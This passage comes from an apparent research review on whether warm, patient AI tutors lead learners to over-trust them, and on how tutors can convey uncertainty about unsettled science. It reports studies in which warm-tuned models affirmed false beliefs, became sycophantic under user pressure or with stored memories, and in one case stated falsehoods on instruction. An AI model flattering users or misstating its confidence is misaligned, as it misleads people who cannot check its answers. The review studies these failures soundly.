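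Students with the polite chatbot were slightly better at telling true answers from false ones than students with the neutral chatbot. They chose the false answer on 20 percent of questions, and the neutral group did so on 25 percent. These appear to be shares of all 30 questions, because the quiz scores would otherwise be impossibly high. If so, students accepted about two-thirds of the false answers from the polite chatbot and five-sixths from the neutral one. They accepted roughly nine-tenths of the true answers from both. The two groups reported about the same trust in the chatbot.

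The polite chatbot was hardly warm, so this result may not be the reverse of a rapport effect, even though it looks like one. Pak and colleagues had another chatbot add two politeness markers, such as "with respect", to each answer. The polite version of the Hearst Castle answer ends with the claim that Fabbroni's contribution "warrants polite further inquiry", which is odd enough that anyone might read it twice. Students with the polite chatbot did report more mental effort, and Pak and colleagues think that the wording made them pay closer attention. Unlike learners asking about unsettled research, the students also found out after each question whether they had answered correctly, which could teach them that the chatbot was sometimes wrong.

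Compliments are closer to what friendly chatbots do. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 Americans discussed driverless cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and either moved toward their opinion or kept presenting both sides.

Praise made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, and people who felt this also reported more trust. But praise combined with agreement made it seem less genuine. On a seven-point scale, people rated its authenticity at 3.55 when it praised them and came to agree with them, and at 4.03 when it praised them but kept presenting both sides. When its tone was neutral, the chatbot that came to agree scored higher than the one that kept presenting both sides, at 4.09 compared with 3.71. People who found the chatbot less authentic also tended to trust it less. One participant compared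 the chatbot that praised and agreed to a "yes man". Another, whose neutral chatbot had agreed with him, attributed its agreement to the quality of his own arguments.

The neutral, agreeable chatbot also reinforced people's existing opinions most often, in 73 percent of cases, though Sun and Wang found no significant change in attitudes overall. If our learner says she has read that dark energy is weakening, a tutor that calmly agrees might convince her more than one that calls it a brilliant observation, and making the tutor less effusive would not remove that danger.

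These differences are modest, and the participants barely noticed the change in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as friendliness and the neutral one 4.81. They were also exchanging opinions, whereas a learner asking about dark energy wants a fact.

Premise 3 has weaker support than the claim that people form bonds with AI. Friendly wording reliably makes a machine seem warmer, but in these experiments its effect on reliance was small, zero on average, or negative when the flattery was obvious. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week study, warm chatbots had a similarly small effect, raising self-reported reliance by 2.7 points out of 100. In the invented example, rapport added 5 points to the learner's belief. This evidence doesn't rule out an increase that large after months of lessons, but a friendly tone alone would probably add less.

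### Patience and repetition

Patience is a tutor's readiness to repeat, rephrase and wait without showing irritation or judgement. It is distinct from warmth, since a tutor can be patient in a flat, businesslike tone. Patience also changes what a learner does and hears, so it might affect her beliefs even if she feels no bond with the tutor.

A warm, patient tutor should protect a learner in one way, because she can ask "are you sure?" or "how do you know?" as often as she likes without fear of looking stupid. That freedom was one reason Pal and colleagues' students turned to chatbots. If she asks how anyone measures dark energy, and then what else could explain the result, she may learn that the answer depends on which supernovae astronomers include. With an impatient tutor, she might have stopped at the first reply. This only helps if the tutor's later answers are more candid than its first,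 and if she questions the tutor instead of just asking it to simplify the same claim.

A tutor's patience also works against the learner, because a patient tutor repeats claims and people tend to find a statement more believable when they have met it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino demonstrated it in 1977. In three sessions two weeks apart, they had students rate how likely various plausible statements were to be true. Some statements appeared in every session, and the students found these more believable each time, whether they were true or false. Ratings for statements that appeared only once did not rise across the sessions.

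The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements more believable even when they contradicted facts people knew. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber later repeated trivia statements up to 27 times. Belief kept rising, but the second exposure had the largest effect and each further one added less.

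Hearing a claim again from the same source gives a learner almost no new evidence, as Goldman's point about echoed opinions implies, but people don't seem to discount the repetition. In a 2007 paper, Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues showed that hearing one member of a group repeat an opinion made people think it was more widespread in the group, even though they knew it came from one person.

Suppose our learner doesn't follow the tutor's answer about dark energy and asks for it again, then for an analogy, then for a summary to put in her notes. If each version includes the statement that dark energy is weakening, she has heard it four times in ten minutes. By the end, she may feel that she understands the claim and feel sure of it, partly because of the repetition. Including the doubt about the evidence each time would make the doubt familiar too, but a tutor is most likely to leave it out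 of the summary.

The experiments on repetition used isolated statements, mostly trivia, and usually repeated them word for word. Participants did not ask to hear them again. A tutor rephrases and gives reasons, and a learner who thinks critically about those reasons may be less affected. So it is unclear how strong the effect would be in a lesson.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of a tutor's patience on what learners believe. Parasuraman and Miller's simulator study came closest, because the rude system in it was largely impatient, interrupting people and pressing them to take the next step before they had finished the last one. It measured performance and trust among people diagnosing engine faults, and it didn't vary how often the system repeated a claim. A test for tutors would have to vary the tutor's willingness to explain again separately from the number of times the learner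 hears the claim. Otherwise an effect of repetition could be mistaken for an effect of rapport.

### Should a children's tutor say "I"?

Regulators have had to decide how human an AI tutor should seem before this evidence was available. In *Generative AI* (2026), England's Department for Education set safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges. Under these standards, developers should avoid statements such as "I think" and use wording such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". They should also avoid giving tutors names or avatars that suggest a person, or designing them to build personal relationships with pupils. The standards allow exceptions for short role-play exercises, for example in language practice.

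The Department for Education cites emotional dependence and harm to children's social development as the reasons for its rules. Believing too much of what an AI tutor says is a different risk, but the rule that products should not tell a pupil "You can trust me" touches on it.

In *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, Hills and Henkel (2026) question whether the rule on "I" achieves its purpose. Henkel helped build Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor, and his team focused on keeping conversations on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult. Hills and Henkel cite a study in which an expressive, human-like voice did not leave adults with worse wellbeing than text did. How much people used the chatbot and how they saw it mattered more.

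*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,530 American adults used a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "The system" and replied in text alone or in text and speech. The pronoun made no difference to how human or trustworthy the model seemed, but adding speech made it seem more human. In an earlier experiment with 2,165 people, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), "I" made people rate the information as more accurate in only one of the contexts tested, while speech raised those ratings more generally. If the aim is to stop children believing a tutor because it seems human, its voice deserves more attention than its pronouns.

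Supporters of the rule can fairly answer that a six-year-old may take "I" more literally than a forty-year-old does, and that a ban would be easy for developers to follow. But the ban could make it harder for a tutor to sound unsure, because "I think" is one of the simplest ways to do so. Zhou and colleagues cite a medical study in which people were less likely to rely on an answer when the hedge contained a personal pronoun. A tutor that may not say "I'm not sure" can still say "scientists disagree about this", which is more informative for dark energy. But it also needs an equally plain way to tell a child that its own answer might be wrong.

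## Whether a warmer tutor is a less accurate one

Premise 4 is that the tutor makes more mistakes on questions the learner can't check than on school physics, and that warmth makes its answers worse.

### Textbook physics and new research

Even a recent model's knowledge soon goes out of date. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, their knowledge ends in June 2026. Without a web search, a tutor built on either would not know about July's DESI measurement.

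A tutor that does search still has to summarise what it finds, and models tend to make findings sound broader than they are. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity (so that a result about some patients became one about patients in general), changed a result from past to present tense, or turned it into a recommendation.

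Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries did. Telling it to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than ChatGPT-4o, while the Claude models stayed close to the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries of some medical articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

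A broader claim can still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check which ones were. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. But a tutor could broaden a claim about dark energy in the same way, turning "changing dark energy fit three years of data better" into "dark energy is changing", and the learner would have no way to notice the difference.

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested current models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers about language models. The papers were all published after the models' training, and he kept them out of the models' searches, so the right answer each time was that nobody had studied the question yet. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent right when Zyskind asked for a yes or no, but when he asked in the ordinary way, only 8 percent of its answers stated plainly that the question was open. Most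 of the others acknowledged that it was open but described earlier work as having done most of the research.

All six leading systems showed such a gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. They did much better when a published paper had answered the question, stating this plainly in 88 to 100 percent of cases. Part of the problem was how they described the papers they cited. In 34 of 43 cases where a model presented a paper as nearly answering an open question, the paper differed from the question in several important ways. When the models checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 claims.

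More capable models may not solve this. Across 22 models that read the same papers, the more capable ones were better at judging whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers differed more from that judgment.

This complicates the advice to ask a tutor which researchers disagree about dark energy instead of which are right. A tutor can find all the relevant papers and still make the matter sound half settled. But Zyskind's questions were about whether anyone had done a particular study. The dark energy dispute has had so much coverage that a tutor may describe it better.

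Neither study compares a model's error rate on textbook physics with its error rate on unsettled physics, so the 95 and 75 in the running example are still invented. The direction of the errors is clearer than their number, since models in both studies made research sound more settled than it was.

### Five models retrained to be warm

The main evidence that warmth reduces accuracy is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026). (Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the three-week study of affirming chatbots.) The three researchers took 1,617 real conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. The instructions, printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), told GPT-4o to keep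 every factual detail while adding empathy, reassurance and "a warm, familiar tone suggesting ongoing rapport".

Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned five models, continuing their training on the small set of rewritten conversations. The models ranged from Llama-8b, which can run on a good home computer, to GPT-4o. Each original model and its warm version answered questions from four tests, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

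The warm versions made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. In relative terms, the increase averaged 60 percent, because the original models had low error rates on some tests. For example, a model that goes from 10 wrong answers in 100 to 17 is 7 points worse but makes 70 percent more errors.

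The abstract reports a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. The average gap reached that range only when the researchers added something personal to the question. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London"), 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and 12.1 when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion. Warm models were also about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

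The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example in which two versions of a model were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version called the question an intriguing piece of history and said that declassified American documents supported the idea that he had escaped.

The result for sadness matters for tutoring because learners who are stuck and feel stupid most want a kind tutor. A learner's fondness for her tutor may matter less. When users expressed closeness to the model, the accuracy gap between the warm and original versions did not differ significantly from the gap on plain questions. When they expressed admiration or deference, the gap shrank to 5.24 points.

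Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that people who want to be kind often soften a hard truth or tell a white lie, so warm language and accommodating content tend to occur together in the human writing that models learn from. Training a model to produce more of one may then produce more of the other. The second is that the people who rated replies during the models' earlier training may have preferred warm replies to correct ones. The study did not test either explanation, but the first would explain why the models became less accurate even though the replies they were trained on were supposed to keep all their facts.

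Several checks make it less likely that the training simply damaged the models. Warm versions did about as well as the originals on mathematical word problems and on a broad multiple-choice test, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the multiple-choice test. The warm versions wrote shorter replies, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better.

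The unchanged maths scores are a problem for a learner who relies on a tutor's track record. A warm tutor might solve problems about blocks and slopes as well as ever, so checking its solutions would not show her whether warmth had made its other answers less accurate.

### Is warmth to blame?

Telling a model to be direct and concise might improve its answers, so a cold style is not a neutral control. Training the model on the original replies would be a better one. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using 15,870 conversations and three models with about eight billion parameters each (the numbers adjusted during training).

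Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama's score on maths problems fell by 14 points after training on the original replies and rose by 2 after training on the warm ones. On common misconceptions, its score fell by 9 points in both cases. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions.

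This objection to the *Nature* result is serious for small models but weaker for large ones. Ibrahim and colleagues used a tenth as many conversations, and their cold-control models were at least four times the size of those Shi and colleagues trained. If fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, the cold versions should have become worse too, and on the whole they didn't.

Shi and colleagues' second experiment also suggests that warmth causes some of the damage. They trained the same models on examples that resembled the test questions, and most of the damage disappeared. But warm training still lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Models trained to vary their tone by task, using warmth only for emotional support, scored higher on that test than the warm models. With the chat data, however, the warm models had scored higher on honesty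 than those trained on the original replies, so the effect depends on more than tone.

Another objection is that academic researchers did the fine-tuning. A commercial developer has a longer training process and can reward a model for being both warm and correct. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that every way of making a model warm has the same effect.

A company that builds a tutor on someone else's model may, instead of retraining it, make it warmer with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with three models and found smaller, less consistent losses in accuracy than with retraining. When users stated false beliefs, though, accuracy fell by as much as 12 points in one model and 14 in another.

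In Shi and colleagues' experiments, prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its trivia score from 73 to 62 percent. The model scored best on trivia when prompted to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. With the prompt for constant warmth, Llama's maths score rose from 39 to 65 percent, perhaps because the long instructions also helped it reason, but its score on medical reasoning halved.

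*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found similarly mixed results when it gave 13 small models agreeable or disagreeable personalities. Agreeableness made some models much more sycophantic, but it had no effect on others or made them less so. Warmth can therefore make a model less accurate, and did in most of the larger tests, but a developer who checks for the problem has a good chance of avoiding it.

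### What developers measure

Developers now measure sycophancy themselves. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic searched a million conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9 percent of these and in 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when the user pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't. Anthropic thinks this happens partly because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, an explanation close to Ibrahim and colleagues'.

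Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations in which users pushed back. When tested on continuing real conversations that had already gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't say how much the new training helped. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was also markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

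Progress has been uneven. According to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to say something false if it judged the falsehood harmless. It was also less likely than Mythos 5 to decline factual questions it had to answer from memory, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A tutor with that tendency would say "I don't know" less often.

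None of these figures is an error rate for a tutor. Anthropic's study of advice excluded requests for objective information, such as a question about dark energy.

### Long conversations and stored memories

After forty hours of lessons, a tutor may have a long record of what the learner thinks. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how such a record affects a model. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without the students' conversations or a short profile based on those conversations.

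The profiles made most of the models more agreeable, by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even when given artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so the mere presence of earlier conversation can make a model more agreeable.

Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models often abandoned correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" The question is still worth asking, but if the tutor changes its answer, the learner should ask what evidence supports the change.

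Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, used questions with right answers, which makes their study more relevant to lessons. They simulated short conversations in which a user stated a misconception, and later asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often the model switched from the right answer it had given without any context to the user's wrong one.

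On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched 1.1 percent of the time when it saw the whole conversation, and between 2.6 and 3.7 percent when it had only notes. On moral questions, the rate rose from 5.7 percent to as much as 41.2 percent. The notes tended to include what the user believed but omit the assistant's correction. The rates on moral questions fell sharply when users had admitted their mistake.

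Memory could also help. When users had stated correct beliefs, notes of those beliefs led models to answer correctly about four in ten of the science questions they had previously got wrong. So a learner should tell her tutor when she changes her mind. Otherwise it may keep a note that she thinks dark energy is weakening, and favor that view in its answers months later.

Other information in the notes may also affect accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) lists deference to expertise as one way memories cause errors, because a model may echo a user's mistaken opinion if its notes describe the user as an expert. A tutor that has recorded its pupil's excellent progress in physics might contradict her less often.

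When OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, it said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of memory increasing sycophancy broadly. Willison quotes the statement on his blog. The small effects that Bensal and colleagues found on science questions are compatible with it.

### Separating the answers from the listener

If warmth makes a tutor less accurate, a learner can over-trust it more without becoming more credulous. In the running example, learners give 90 percent credence to the friendly tutor's research answers and 85 percent to the curt tutor's, though both tutors are right 75 percent of the time. Suppose that making the friendly tutor warm also lowers its accuracy by 7 points, to 68 percent. If learners still give its answers 90 percent credence, their over-trust rises from 15 points to 22. Ibrahim and colleagues found an average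 loss of roughly 7 points, but all their questions had settled answers, and nobody seems to have measured the loss on unsettled ones.

The friendly tutor is then right 68 times in 100, and its learner over-trusts it by 22 points, compared with 10 points for the curt tutor's learner. Of the 12-point difference, 5 points come from the effect of rapport on the learner's trust and 7 from the effect of warmth on the tutor's accuracy. An experiment that gave people a warm or a plain chatbot and counted the false claims they believed would combine the two effects.

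Researchers have to hold a tutor's answers constant to measure how warmth affects the learner, but they can measure how it affects accuracy by giving each tutor the same questions and marking the replies. The questions should include messages from real lessons, because a warm tutor may lead learners to admit more often that they are miserable or to volunteer a half-formed theory. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models lost the most accuracy after messages like these, and a test of plain questions would miss that larger loss.

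## How a tutor should express uncertainty about frontier science

Even a very accurate tutor will misreport some current research, and learners will ask it questions that nobody can answer yet. "I'm not sure" would fit both cases, as well as a question that specialists have answered but the tutor can't explain to a beginner. A learner who can't check the answer needs to know which case applies. She should look up a claim the tutor may have misremembered, keep an open mind about one that specialists dispute, and believe one that they have proved, even if she can't follow the proof.

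### Three reasons for doubt

A tutor may misreport research because the model learned a paper's findings incorrectly, or because its training ended before the latest measurement. A search usually fixes either problem, so the tutor should state the limits of its own information, for example by saying, "What I have on this ends in June, and there may be newer results." The learner then knows to look for newer results or ask the tutor to do so.

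If a field hasn't settled a question, a search will only show that experts disagree. A tutor asked whether dark energy is weakening can then confidently say that cosmologists disagree. "I'm not sure whether dark energy is weakening" is a worse reply, because it suggests that somebody else knows the answer.

Specialists accept the quantum computing theorem, and the tutor can report it correctly but can't give our learner the reasons. The tutor should state the theorem without hedging, because a doubtful tone would make a proved theorem sound like an open question. It should also mention that Lean has checked the proof and say what it can't explain: "I can tell you what the theorem says but can't show you why it's true, because the proof uses 25 pages of mathematics you haven't met." If the tutor offers an analogy, it should say where the analogy fails.

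A percentage doesn't show why the tutor is uncertain. Suppose the tutor gives the theorem 70 percent because it half remembers the announcement, and gives the claim that dark energy is weakening 70 percent because the evidence leans that way. A learner who spends ten minutes looking up each should end up almost certain of the theorem but no surer about dark energy.

A tutor can also have more than one reason to be uncertain. For example, a tutor built on a model trained up to mid-2025 would have old figures on a question that was already unsettled. It should tell the learner that the figures are old and that the question was unsettled even when they were current.

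### Hedges

Designers can show a model's uncertainty with numbers, graphics or words, according to a review of earlier work in *U-Lens* (2026). Chatbots mostly use words, and small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an AI answer after each of several dozen opening phrases. The rate was 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of four, so each probably rests on about 25 responses, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise. The drop for "not sure" is too large to be noise. People seem to treat an unsure answer as no answer, which would be a mistake with dark energy, where the evidence does lean one way.

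Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. They gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw answers from an imaginary AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one group, half the answers began with something like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with something like "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The rest saw no hedges.

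The first-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it, and they got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggests that they improved because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, none statistically significant.

England's rule against "I think" may therefore leave a tutor with only impersonal hedges, the weaker kind of warning. But Kim and colleagues' questions all had known answers, so "there is uncertainty" described them badly. Nobody seems to have tested impersonal hedges on open questions, where they would be accurate.

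Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The extra doubt probably improved participants' accuracy because the system was wrong half the time and they could use any other source. Learners would gain little from random hedges by a physics tutor that is right 95 times in 100, and a learner asking about dark energy has no other source that could tell her the answer.

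### Fitting the words to the model's confidence

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on answers likely to be wrong. Language models have some of the information needed for this. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, which researchers can use as a measure of its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that information reaches the user. They showed 301 people answers from three models, all now outdated, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

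The models' ordinary explanations conveyed very little of the models' confidence to readers. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models gave the right one a higher probability 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who read the explanations rated the right one higher only about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would get 50 percent. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

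Steyvers and colleagues then instructed the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to write at different lengths. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For one model, the long version was about 115 words, the short one 34, and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" nine. A patient tutor that explains dark energy at length may therefore make learners more confident in its answer than they should be. A short answer is safer when the tutor has only one old abstract to go on.

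The researchers simulated the effect of matching a model's wording to its confidence by keeping only the existing ratings where the two happened to match. In these ratings, people judged the answers much more accurately, though the models' own probabilities were still more accurate. No participant used a model that matched its words to its confidence throughout.

People's own answers did not improve, however. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time, and when they disagreed they were usually wrong. Better hedging helped people judge when to doubt the model, but not which answer to choose instead. A learner asking about current research is in the same position, though knowing when to doubt is still useful to her because she can leave the question open.

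The method may also work less well for frontier science. Steyvers and colleagues could compare a model's confidence with the correct answers, but nobody knows whether dark energy is weakening. The probability a model gives may partly reflect how often writers have said that it is.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists and journalists often leave uncertainty out because they fear people will stop trusting them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a short report about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One version of the unemployment report gave the number of unemployed people in the UK as 1,484,000. A second added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third replaced the range with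 a note that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Readers who were told of no uncertainty rated their trust in the number at 4.52 out of 7. Those who got the range rated it at 4.31, a difference that could be chance, and those who got the verbal statement rated it at 3.51. Trust in the people who wrote the report varied less. It was 4.55 with no uncertainty, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the verbal statement.

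The pattern held across the four online experiments. When van der Bles and colleagues combined them, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and an explicit verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 and 0.21, respectively. In the experiment on migration figures, people with negative attitudes toward immigration reacted to the uncertainty much as people with positive ones did. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Those who saw a range noticed that the figure was less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

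The range extends only about 5 percent either side of the unemployment estimate, which justifies a small loss of trust. The phrase "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess the size of the range, and they seem to have guessed a wider one. Vague statements of uncertainty may therefore reduce trust more than they should.

The researchers also found that adding the word "estimated" to a figure did not make people see it as any less certain, so a tutor that adds "may" to a sentence might not warn the learner either. People hardly reacted when the researchers halved or doubled the range, because they had nothing to compare it with. "Three sigma" would mean just as little to our learner unless the tutor added that physicists usually want five.

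These experiments concern numbers that might be slightly wrong. With dark energy, the doubt is about whether the effect exists, so a range expresses only part of the uncertainty. The participants also had no history with the source, unlike a learner who has talked to the same tutor for months.

### Confidence labels and sources

In a newer test, *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a dose of blood pressure medicine, or the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons. Some answers were wrong, such as one that gave the block's acceleration as 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. Depending on their group, people saw a label reading high or low confidence, a percentage (85 or 30), icons for the chatbot's sources, icons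 with a sentence on whether the sources agreed, or nothing extra.

People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a tiny difference for such different signals. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about as much. Labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, but many comparisons with answers that had no indicator showed no difference. Revealing whether the answer was correct affected trust far more than anything else. Trust also fell further, on average, among people who had seen a high-confidence answer.

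A learner never gets that revelation about a claim she cannot check, so if these results carry over, a label changes her belief a little and nothing later corrects it.

Eight interviews in the same project help explain why labels have so little effect. People disagreed about what an AI's "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several changed their minds during the interview. Learners who hear a tutor say it is "85 percent confident" may therefore reach different conclusions about whether to check the answer.

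The low-confidence answer about the block also included a warning that "there may be disagreement in the math world", but nobody disputes Newton's second law. Any uncertainty was probably about the chatbot's own arithmetic. A learner who believed the warning would wrongly conclude that experts disagree about the physics.

Links to sources don't solve this problem either. They let a careful learner check the answer, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites work in which citations raised trust even when they weakly supported the answer.

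### Disclaimers, warnings and labels in lessons

Three studies have tested warnings or reassurances with real learners. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave a GPT-4 tutor to a university database class in spring 2024. The 199 students who completed the assignment first answered a hard question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor often explained the question badly. On average, consulting it lowered students' marks by 0.1 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by about one point out of seven.

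For half the students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check it. These students lost 0.05 marks on average and the others lost 0.14, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The students who saw the reminders also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor. But none of them mentioned the reminders in their comments afterwards, and Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may wear off. After forty hours, a learner will have seen the same reminder on hundreds of correct replies.

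We can learn less from the Tokyo experiment than it first seems. Pupils saw three warnings to think critically about a cartoon fox's guidance. The warnings led them to ask the fox for more hints, but made no difference to how many errors they made or how long they took. Cancelled classes kept many pupils from sitting the final test, so Nagashima and colleagues could not report whether the warnings affected learning. They suggest that pupils may have asked for more hints to clarify ones they doubted, or because the warnings made them less sure of themselves. If the second explanation is right, the warnings would hardly protect pupils from a tutor's mistakes.

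Reassurance may be more useful when a person vouches for the material. In *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026), a teaching assistant at a British university checked AI-generated podcasts, question lists and study guides for half of an economics course. The material was labelled "AI-generated and academically verified", and students could see her name. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Another had been listening for mistakes until seeing the label, then relaxed and learned. A third said the label made him more critical, because he could stop asking whether the material was right and ask deeper questions.

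The students scored 2.34 marks out of 50 higher on that half of the exam than the previous year's results and the other half of the course would predict. But they received the new material and the label together, so Dang and Nguyen can't say whether the label helped. Most of the difference also came from a fall in marks on the other half. The interviews with 36 students are better evidence of how people understood the label than of how it affected their beliefs.

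This trust rests partly on a relationship, but it seems reasonable because the assistant they knew had compared the material with the course. Checking took most of the half hour or so spent on each week's set. Dang and Nguyen warn that the label may stay in use after the checking stops if the volume of material grows. A teacher also can't check a live conversation in advance, but she could check a page on dark energy that the tutor draws on against the papers it cites, then sign and date it. Few school physics teachers could judge whether those papers were right, so the label should state only that the page summarizes them faithfully.

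### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to admit when it doesn't know. Claude may choose kind words, but it should not mislead or flatter people, be deliberately vague, or encourage a reliance on it that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic accepts that people depend on sources they can't check, such as a doctor or an encyclopedia. It considers this healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust would change if its reliability did, which is close to Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust.

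In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does, in ordinary language unless the user wants a number. It ranked a confident right answer as most helpful, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also asked the models not to flatter users, to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question, and to help people reach their own conclusions without pushing an agenda.

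On an open question, a tutor can be both confident and right by saying "nobody knows yet", so OpenAI's ranking rewards boldness less than it seems to. The preference for everyday words is harder to defend, since van der Bles and colleagues found that vague verbal doubt lowered trust much more than a numerical range did. Both companies' rules describe aims, and current models can fall far short of them. In Zyskind's tests, most of the models' ordinary answers made open research questions sound largely answered.

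### Who found it, how, and who disagrees

A tutor can describe the state of the evidence, instead of giving a hedge or a percentage, by saying who found the result, by what method, whether anyone has repeated it and who disagrees. A tutor would have to read carefully to do this accurately for dark energy.

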